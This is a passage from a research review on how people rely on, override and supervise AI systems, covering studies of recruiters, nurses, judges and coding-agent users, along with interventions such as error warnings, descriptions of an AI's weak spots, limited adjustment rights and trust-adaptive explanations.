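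Overconfidence probably explains some of the harmful overrides. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, who also worked on the radiology study, describes an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% sure a statement was true. Most of their mistakes came from overestimating the accuracy of their own information. The radiologists judged their own information about right but underestimated the AI's accuracy. Both errors lead to the same kind of override, but the fact-checkers needed to learn the limits of their own information, while the radiologists needed to learn how accurate the AI was.

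Accountability can lead people to override a recommendation or to follow it. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation may be blamed for any later crime, while a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the algorithm. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which fits the idea that they reduced the judges' liability for mistakes.

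Incentives can also reduce overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often, then soon returned to their usual rate. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so overriding less did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions. Amazon's managers, by contrast, had an incentive to override, because a shortage of workers would hurt output in their own area.

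Some people may simply want the final say. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants were consistently more willing to adopt an algorithm that recommended prices than one that set prices for them. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% and fell over time, particularly when the algorithm had full control. A wish for control would explain this, but so would strategy, because a seller who keeps the final say can still undercut a competitor. The experiment also measured whether people adopted an algorithm, not how often they override one already in use.

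The account proposes that people override a correct AI because it has disappointed their expectations, but this explanation has the least direct evidence. To test it properly, researchers would need to show that a person expected almost no errors, saw one, and then overrode the AI more often when it was right. The bail researchers surveyed judges about the factors they considered, and the Zalando researchers interviewed managers, some of whom distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked. Neither group measured how accurate people expected the algorithm to be. The main results from the car-parts retailer are about profits, and the Amazon messages came from managers who were already complaining.

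The quiz and radiology studies come a little closer. In the quiz study, teams' choices of AI agents showed which agents they thought were better and roughly matched the agents' actual performance, but didn't show whether anyone expected an agent to be flawless. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave the AI by analyzing their diagnoses, and took no position on whether a mistaken idea of the AI explained that weight. If the radiologists were mistaken about the AI, they probably thought it was worse than it was.

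Researchers did ask about expectations in the older experiments on camouflaged soldiers and student forecasts. But participants chose only once whose answers would count towards their reward, and could not override the machine case by case.

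## Does confidence in an AI lead people to check too little?

A person who believes that an AI never makes mistakes has no reason to watch it or step in. The account under test implies that such a person checks too little until the AI first fails and interferes too much afterwards. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) describe this sequence for AI agents in *Plan-Then-Execute*, suggesting that people rely too much on a convincing but wrong answer until they notice the problem, after which their trust may drop sharply and they may stop using the system. They inferred this partly from earlier research and did not test it.

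Most studies of over-reliance cover only the period before people turn against the AI. People who don't expect the AI to be perfect can also check too little, for example because checking is tedious.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from 2022, models a recruiter who has to decide whether a candidate is good enough to interview. An AI gives the candidate a score, *s*, between 0 and 1. If a share *p* of all candidates are good, the recruiter can work out the probability that this one is:

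P(good) = *p*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*p*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

Here *a* is the AI's precision. When *a* is 1, the score carries no information. As *a* grows, the probability moves closer to 1 for scores above one half and closer to 0 for scores below one half.

The recruiter gets a payoff of 1 for a correct decision and can either go along with the AI or study the résumé. Studying it always reveals the truth but reduces the payoff by *C*, a number between 0 and ½, to 1 − *C*. The recruiter therefore studies the résumé only when P(good) lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, where the AI has left enough doubt to justify the effort. The table shows the formulas' results when half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.1.

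| Accuracy of AI alone | Résumés the recruiter studies | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure chance) | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
| 99% | 3% | 99.8% |

The 85% AI leads to slightly worse decisions than the 75% AI, because the recruiter studies fewer résumés and more of the AI's errors get through. But if *C* is 0.3, the 85% AI leads to better decisions, with 93% correct compared with 91% for the 75% AI.

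The recruiter in this model knows that the AI makes mistakes and exactly how accurate it is, but skips some checks because the likely gain is too small. Inattention therefore doesn't prove that someone expects the AI to be perfect.

The model also implies that people who underrate an AI make better decisions, because they check more. That depends on the assumption that checking always reveals the truth. A real recruiter who studies a résumé may still misjudge it and replace the AI's correct answer with a wrong one.

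### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the argument by hiring 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and judged only whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The résumés came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

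One group worked without AI. The other three received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and the instructions stated its accuracy. Everyone judged the first four résumés alone. On the next eight, the recruiters with an AI saw its recommendations. Everyone learned after each of these 12 decisions whether it was correct. The results below come from the last 32 résumés, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures are the averages for recruiters without AI plus the paper's estimated effects.

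| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over-99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score out of 10 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per résumé | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks per résumé | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The paper's best-known result is that recruiters did better with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. Their share of correct decisions was only about one percentage point higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (*P* about 0.5). The difference came close to statistical significance (*P* about 0.05) only in the score out of 10, which gave the most points for confident correct answers and the fewest for confident wrong ones. The weaker AI may therefore have improved recruiters' sense of when they were right more than it improved their decisions.

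The evidence on effort is also mixed. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent clearly longer on each résumé, by about ten seconds, but those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. The weaker AI therefore seems to have made people more careful than usual, while the better one did not make them noticeably less careful. The number of clicks, which uncovered sections of the résumé, did not differ significantly between the groups.

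Popular accounts leave out these complications. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", and Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, writes that recruiters with better AI "blindly followed" it. Yet these recruiters rejected about 26% of its recommendations when only about 15% were wrong, and they would have been right 85% of the time if they had copied it. Combining these figures with the share of correct decisions gives a rough estimate that, out of every 100 decisions, they wrongly rejected good advice in about 18 and wrongly accepted bad advice in about 7. This suggests that needless overriding caused more errors than inattention did.

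Recruiters with the best AI were told in the instructions that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still overrode about 15% of its recommendations, almost always needlessly. They also kept checking its work, spending about as long on each résumé as recruiters without AI. Either they didn't believe the accuracy figure or they wanted to judge for themselves anyway.

More experienced recruiters gained less than newer ones from the best AI but more from the 75% AI. Dell'Acqua thinks they were more willing to follow their own judgement, which helped when the AI was often wrong and hurt when it was nearly always right. Recruiters using the weaker AI had almost the same lead over the group without AI in the second half of the 32 résumés as in the first, although his paper describes them as learning to work better with it.

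Fact-checkers can make too little effort as well as be overconfident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that people worked less when the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight. A person can make both mistakes by skimming a claim because the AI seems sure, then rejecting the AI's answer based on that quick look.

### Misled without being lazy

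People can follow bad advice for reasons other than too little effort. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe their study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten real past cases from intensive care and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who turned out to need emergency attention and low ratings to the others.

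Participants worked in four different set-ups:

- without AI
- with the AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- with the patient's vital signs, on which the AI had marked the relevant data
- with both the estimate and the marked data

Participants did 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding the marked data to a prediction made no significant difference, even though it gave people something to check the prediction against. Marked data alone had a similar but weaker effect.

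These percentages describe extremes, so they don't show how much the tool would help or harm on an ordinary ward, but they do show why average accuracy is a poor guide. The AI did poorly on some cases that participants handled easily by themselves. Its mistakes on these cases should have been the easiest to catch, but participants who saw its misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for routine cases and vice versa.

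Participants often couldn't tell when the AI was wrong, and its prediction seems to have changed how they read the case. Morey and colleagues say they were neither slacking nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. A nurse who sees a low risk estimate may think a slightly raised heart rate is harmless. This could happen even to someone who knows that the AI makes mistakes, and telling them to pay more attention may not help. However, almost all the participants were students, and the researchers' description doesn't include how accurate participants expected the AI to be.

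More direct evidence on trust comes from research in which people could choose whether to consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the ready acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". PsyPost's *high trust in ai leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds* gives the main figures from the first study. People opened the chat in more than half of the trials. When they did, they followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80%. Accuracy was about 46% without AI, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong.

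Participants who said they generally trusted technology were more likely to defer to the chatbot, which supports the idea that confidence leads to less checking. But general trust in technology is much weaker than believing that a machine never errs. People may also have opened the chat mostly when they were unsure of the answer, so the 80% figure probably overstates how readily they would give up an answer they felt sure of.

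### How supervision changes with experience

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to decide how closely to watch it, as well as whether to accept its answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the most detailed data on how closely users watch agents. It studies Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks for permission before each action. Users can turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic measured interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

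| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

In the first row, new users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had about 750. The 5% figure is for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic sees a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, and so rarely has to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. If experience simply made people complacent, they would presumably approve more and interrupt less, so the rise in interruptions suggests that at least some of these users are still watching.

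Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and some may turn on automatic approval because they find permission requests annoying. People who were unhappy with the agent may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody's trust had changed. A user who interrupts more often can still miss most errors, and neither figure counts the errors that nobody caught.

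People may supervise AI agents less on harder tasks. In a study of agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Lower involvement doesn't necessarily mean greater confidence, since approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

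Anthropic thinks that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Among its staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the idea that people had been intervening more than they needed to, but they may also have intervened less because the agent was making fewer mistakes.

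### Who stops the work, and why

As tasks got harder, people interrupted the agent more often, but the agent's requests for clarification rose faster. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The table lists the most common reasons.

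| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other data for finding faults | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
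| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many interruptions have little to do with distrust. A developer who stops the agent to run a test personally may be happy with its work. The largest category also combines interruptions that suggest poor communication with ones that don't. For example, a developer might interrupt to explain the billing module's unusual date format, which they should have mentioned at the start, or to stop the agent from making a bad fix.

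These figures cannot show whether an interruption was needed, because nobody knows what the agent would have done if the user had let it continue. It might have corrected its own mistake. Claude inferred the reasons from the record of each session, and privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the underlying data to check them. The agent may time its own stops just as poorly, asking unnecessary questions or failing to ask an important one.

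All the data on approvals and interruptions come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Software is unusually easy to supervise because users can test it before release. A lawyer can't run an equivalent test on a contract drafted by an agent, so experienced lawyers may not loosen their supervision in the same way. Anthropic groups users by experience rather than by the errors they had seen, so we can't tell from its figures whether people intervened more after a first failure.

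Interruptions are only a small part of how developers correct an agent. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from outside Anthropic, found that users interrupted in 4.5% of turns but pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting failures. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Many wanted the agent to pause in similar situations, such as when instructions were ambiguous.

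*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who also supervise the agent before it acts, while they configure it and plan the work. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. A developer who approves every action automatically may therefore still control the decisions they care about.

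In the later study, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of sessions that had problems, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same step, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. They may have given up because they expected the agent to be perfect, or because they didn't know how to correct it.

### When users can correct the plan

In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people used an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging money and booking flights. The agent, which ran on the old model GPT-3.5, first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, approve or change each action, do both, or do neither. Because the researchers chose tasks with known answers, they could tell whether people had stepped in at the right moments.

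The researchers expected each kind of involvement to improve the results and to make people's trust match the quality of the agent's work. They found no consistent support for any of these four hypotheses. The table gives the results for the plans. Its third column shows how many of the people who could not edit the plans trusted a good one or distrusted a flawed one. Ranges cover two groups, one of which could change the agent's actions later.

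| Task | Agent's plan (out of 5) | Judged it correctly | Plan after editing (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 11–20% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 11–21% | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 3–10% | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 94–97% | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 84–87% | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 81% | 4.6–4.7 |

People trusted nearly every plan, good or bad. Those who could edit the plans were no better at spotting the flawed ones, and they made all three perfect plans worse on average. They therefore checked too little and also interfered too much, without first losing faith in the agent. The edit buttons may, however, have encouraged them to change something.

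Stepping in while the agent worked was more useful, but only in one task, a trip to Japan. The plan for it was perfect, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people change the agent's actions raised the share of correct trips from 3–6% to 22–23%, though most were still wrong. Across all six tasks, the groups' shares of correct results ranged from 47% to 56% and did not differ significantly.

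Involvement also made the work more mentally demanding and lowered people's confidence, but it didn't improve their judgement of when to trust the agent. People who generally trust automated systems tended to be worse at judging whether the agent had done the job correctly (a correlation of −0.17), as did those with more experience of automatic assistants (−0.20). Both correlations are weak, and neither group got noticeably worse results.

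## What helps before the work begins?

People who could correct an AI agent's plans and actions were no better at judging when to trust it, perhaps because that control came too late to change how they saw the agent. Preventive measures aim to shape people's expectations, skills or control before joint work begins. If the account under test is right, the most useful measure would correct the belief that AI makes no mistakes, which might take only a sentence.

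### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can be wrong, which should lead people to give their answers less weight or check them. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one such notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, written to have two plausible diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis per case. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

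Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The trial could have missed a real effect, because its margin of error includes everything from halving the odds of switching to more than doubling them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, so a warning had little room to lower that weight further. If anything, they needed encouragement to consider the advice. Since both diagnoses were defensible, the trial can't show whether a warning helps people catch an answer that is plainly wrong.

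In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on false answers from chatbots, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) similarly conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They also doubt that the warnings give much legal protection, citing a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information.

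### Saying where the AI goes wrong

A general warning gives people the same reason to doubt every answer, so it can't help them choose which ones to override. Information about an AI's strengths and weaknesses might. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared the two approaches by asking 272 people to judge whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and type of job. A control group worked alone. Everyone else saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80% of the time, and three groups learned more about it:

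- One group read beforehand that the AI was 80% accurate and what that meant.
- Another saw how confident the AI was in each prediction.
- A third saw how accurate the AI was for similar people, along with its overall accuracy.

Participants did ten practice cases and then 40 for a bonus, and after each case they learned whether they had been right. The researchers chose the AI's errors so that the figures shown to the last two groups were suitably low for half of those errors and misleadingly high for the other half. The table gives each group's score and how the extra information changed the odds that people would follow the AI, compared with seeing its predictions alone. The changes in odds are calculated from the paper's statistical models.

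| | Told "80% accurate" | Shown confidence | Shown accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 79.6% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Odds of following when AI was right | +32% | +106% | +123% |
| Odds when AI was wrong and figures were low | +38%* | −39% | −45% |
| Odds when AI was wrong and figures were high | +31%* | +179% | +88% |

*Could be due to chance.

People who worked alone got 78.0% right, and those who saw only the predictions got 79.0%, so the general notice added almost nothing. Both groups that saw case-by-case figures did significantly better than people without AI, but they made fewer than two extra correct decisions out of 40. They improved mainly by following the AI more often when it was right.

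The figures also misled people. When the AI was wrong but confident, the odds that people would follow it nearly tripled. How much such information helps therefore depends on how often it is misleading, and the researchers had made it misleading for half of all errors. Participants also saw the figures while they worked, so showing them was only partly a preventive measure.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, used short statements about the types of case an AI handled badly. Their 225 participants each labelled 30 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, or identified 30 satellite photographs or birds. Some worked alone. The rest saw answers that the researchers had set in advance and presented as coming from an AI with 90% accuracy. The answers were right for 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two difficult types,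 such as pairs of similar birds. One group also read how accurate the AI was on a difficult type whenever an item of that type came up.

Ideally, these people would follow the AI on the ordinary items and use their own judgement on the ten flagged ones. The table shows how well they would do if they judged the flagged items as accurately as people without AI judged all 30.

| | Hotel reviews | Satellite photographs |
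|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 56% | About 90% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| AI, with the person deciding flagged items | 82% | 93% |

Knowing an AI's weak spots is most useful to people who can do better than the AI on those cases but not on the others. With the photographs, people had little to gain from knowing them because they hardly needed the AI.

The actual gains were smaller. People who read the descriptions were more accurate than those without AI by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds, with no significant difference on the photographs. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions, which is the fairer comparison. The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers. The AI's answers alone made people less accurate on these birds than having no AI, and the descriptions prevented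 this. Blanchard and colleagues' review says the descriptions improved reliance in all three tasks, but these results do not fully support that claim.

The descriptions didn't improve accuracy on the flagged reviews. For reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right one time in five. Since every review was either genuine or fake, participants could simply have reversed the AI's verdict on these and been right four times in five. They may have needed to be told what to do more than how often the AI was right. A coding team could likewise tell developers to check every date the assistant handles and to mention any unusual format when they assign the work. This would also give developers a reason to share information they might otherwise leave out.

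### Does admitting errors put people off?

However, people who hear about an AI's errors may start rejecting its good answers. The forecasting studies described earlier give this some support, since watching a model make errors made people less willing to bet on it.

Telling people how accurate an AI is lowers their expectations only if they expected more. In the experiments on loans, X-rays and a chemical plant, people rated their helper about 75–85% reliable. A figure of 80% would hardly change their expectations, and a figure of 98% would raise them. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, people who knew that the AI was wrong one time in five followed it more often than people who knew nothing about its accuracy.

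Cabrera and colleagues also found that describing an AI's weak spots made no significant difference to how much people trusted it, how helpful they found it or how likely they were to use it again. On ordinary hotel reviews, where the AI was nearly always right, people given these descriptions scored about 21 points higher than people without AI, while those who saw only the AI's answers scored about 14 points higher. Each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between the two AI groups may be due to chance, but it suggests that the descriptions led people to rely on the AI's good answers more rather than less. People who know where an AI tends to fail may feel safer following it elsewhere.

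Showing people a system's failures is probably riskier than stating its error rate. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) first tested short videos of a robot working in a restaurant. In one version the robot did everything well, and in the other it misunderstood people, behaved rudely and shut down. Seeing the failures lowered people's expectations. They rated the robot's ability to perceive and understand things about a point lower on a seven-point scale, but they also became slightly more uneasy about robots in general, including those that had done nothing wrong.

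In the main study, 415 people watched one of these videos and then saw the same robot make several mistakes in a museum. In some versions, the robot apologised after each mistake and explained it in a sentence, for example by saying that someone's voice had been too quiet. The robot was either Furhat, which stays in one place and has a projected face with a wide range of expressions, or Pepper, which moves around and gestures but has a static face.

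People whose expectations had been lowered were more satisfied with Furhat's explanations than people whose expectations had been raised (3.56 against 3.25 out of 5), and found Furhat more expressive. With Pepper, neither expectations nor explanations made a significant difference. Yadollahi and colleagues suggest that Pepper's mistakes were more disruptive, since it dropped an object. The robots differed in both their mistakes and their bodies, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

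When the robots did not explain their mistakes, people's earlier expectations made no significant difference to their ratings of either robot. This fits poorly with the account under test, which implies that people with higher expectations should react more badly. But the evidence is indirect, because people rated the robots' abilities and expressiveness rather than their trust in them, and nobody had to rely on the robots. The study supports lowering expectations only as a way to make a later explanation more welcome, and only with Furhat.

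### One robot, three introductions

An organisation can also influence expectations by how it introduces an AI, for example by calling it an "employee". Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026) describes a study in which the psychologist Hansol Rheem and his team introduced the same robot in three ways. Participants played a video game set just after a disaster, in which they checked patients' vital signs and decided whom to treat first while the robot gave them subtle hints. The researchers told one group that a person was operating the robot remotely, another that it was an AI working with them, and a third that they were competing against the AI.

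People learned most from a robot when they believed a person was operating it, although Rheem had expected them to learn most when they believed it was autonomous. Those who believed a person was in control also gave the robot credit for their success and found its intentions clearer. People who thought they were working with an AI were more inclined to blame it for failures. Rheem suggests an explanation close to the account under test, which is that many people expect near-perfect performance from an AI and are disappointed when it offers a hint instead of a specific answer. They may then blame it and ignore its advice.

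Not all the results fit this explanation. People with an AI collaborator and people who believed in a human operator both paid attention to the robot's messages more often than the competitors did, so the first group doesn't seem to have stopped listening. Rheem's explanation also depends on people expecting less of a human operator than of an AI, but people in the loan and X-ray experiments trusted a human expert more. Another possibility is that people look harder for the meaning of a hint if they think a person chose it. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to measure what people expected of the robot before the game began.

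The most successful introduction was to say that a person was operating the AI, but employers can't honestly tell staff that, so it is of little practical use. They can present the AI as a collaborator rather than a rival, and people listened to it more when it was introduced that way. This may simply be because players have good reason to be wary of hints from an opponent.

### Practice and training

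People may need practice before they can use what they know about an AI. In Cabrera and colleagues' review task, people who read the descriptions started about as accurate as those who saw only the AI's answers, and did better only later. Their accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points per item, or 18 points over the whole task. In the bird task, people who read the descriptions improved about half as fast. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that a few dozen practice cases before the real work begins could make information about an AI's weaknesses more useful.

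General training in AI doesn't make people immune to its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For a randomly chosen group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

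Teaching people to judge an AI's answers also doesn't teach them to tell it what it needs to know. A team would have to practise volunteering information and asking for it. This should help people who leave out facts from habit or because they don't realise the AI lacks them. It would help less with people who stay silent because they doubt the AI will understand.

Drone teams that volunteered more information tended to perform better, but that doesn't prove that training people to volunteer more would improve results. Members who understand the mission well probably know what their teammates need and also fly better. Extra messages can also be a burden, as they were in the burger game.

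Training is most likely to help if it focuses on facts that only one team member knows. Before handing over a bug fix, a developer could practise listing what the code doesn't show, such as the unusual date format in the billing module. To test this fairly, researchers would give other teams the same amount of practice without this exercise, then compare how many of the necessary facts reached the AI and how good the work was.

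### A small amount of control

People may accept an imperfect AI more readily if they can correct it a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast how well 20 real high-school students had done on a maths test. Before starting, participants chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits. The table shows how many chose the model.

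| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Laboratory (288 people) | Online (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | – | 68% |

People chose the model about as often when they could change each forecast by up to 2 percentiles as when they could change it by five times as much, even though a change of 2 percentiles hardly matters when the model misses by 17.5. Those who chose the model under the 2-percentile limit changed each forecast by only 1.3 on average. They seem to have been attracted by having some say in the result.

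People with this control also made more accurate forecasts, because fewer of them rejected the model outright, not because their changes improved its forecasts. In a third study, 818 people each had to use one method for their first ten forecasts, and those who could not change the model's forecasts did at least as well as those who could. If a company can require its staff to follow a good model, letting them adjust the forecasts may not improve accuracy.

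Letting staff adjust a model's forecasts may make them happier with the model. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied. After learning how far off the first ten forecasts had been, everyone chose a method for the next ten. Of those who had been able to make adjustments, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it that way. Limiting the changes also reduced the harm they did. Among people who chose to adjust the second set, forecasts missed by an average of 17.9 percentiles when changes were limited to 10, and by about 20 when there was no limit.

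Control helped about as much when the forecasts came from another person. In another experiment, letting people make small changes to the forecasts raised the share who chose a human's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose an algorithm's from 46% to 69%. If people were rejecting the algorithm because they expected machines to be perfect, control should have made a bigger difference there. Reluctance to commit to any imperfect source would explain both increases.

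Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits would be a mistake where people have important information that the model lacks, as the car-parts buyers had about new products. It's also unclear how to limit changes to an AI agent's work, because a bug fix has no obvious equivalent to moving a forecast by two percentiles.

### Packing boxes at Alibaba

A company can also predict the changes people will make and plan for them. In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, workers receive instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack in which box and in what order. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Sometimes workers had a better solution based on information the algorithm lacked, and sometimes they were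 unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. An algorithm designed to fill every box as fully as possible may produce an arrangement that works in theory but is awkward to pack by hand.

The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box. A new algorithm then assigned those packages a larger box from the start. For two weeks in 2018, the researchers randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. The experiment involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to a summary of the same paper by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022).

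For the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Some drop in overrides was expected because a worker who already has a larger box has less reason to fetch one, so the drop doesn't mean that workers trusted the new algorithm more. The shorter packing time is better evidence that the change was worthwhile. Larger boxes may cost more, but Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

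Unlike a warning or a training course, this measure did not require workers to think differently about the algorithm. It might also suit Amazon's staffing software if the managers' overrides follow a pattern. But predicting an override doesn't show whether it is a good idea. If Zalando's algorithm had predicted the managers' extra discounts and offered them in advance, the company would have had fewer overrides but would still have suffered the losses that the bad ones caused. Alibaba could give way to its workers because a slightly larger box costs little and saves time.

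## What helps during the work and after a mistake?

Workers get warnings and training before anyone knows how the work will go. A few hours later, one worker may be accepting everything an AI suggests, while another, who has just seen it fail, rejects it all. Help during the work needs to give the first worker a reason to check the suggestions and the second a reason to reconsider them.

### Advice that changes with trust

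Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an AI adviser that presents its advice differently depending on how much the person trusts it. Some participants answered school science questions with two possible answers. Others, all doctors, chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Everyone worked through 30 problems, each in three steps:

1. The person answered alone.
2. The AI gave its own answer and its confidence, and the person made a final choice.
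3. The person learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The system therefore doesn't estimate trust, because it simply asks. The latest rating decided what the person saw with the AI's next answer.

| Trust rating | What the AI added to its answer |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Three or four sentences supporting it |
| 5–8 | Nothing |
| 9–10 | One or two reasons why it might be wrong |

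The researchers chose these limits after watching people use an AI that added nothing to its diagnoses. When doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise.

Supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31% when trust was low, and reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance by 10–23% when trust was high. The 38% fall in inappropriate reliance that the paper highlights is the largest in any setting and combines both kinds of error. These figures cover only moments when trust was very low or very high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

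The same explanations helped less when people saw them with every answer, and doctors who always saw supporting explanations became less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop believing any of them.

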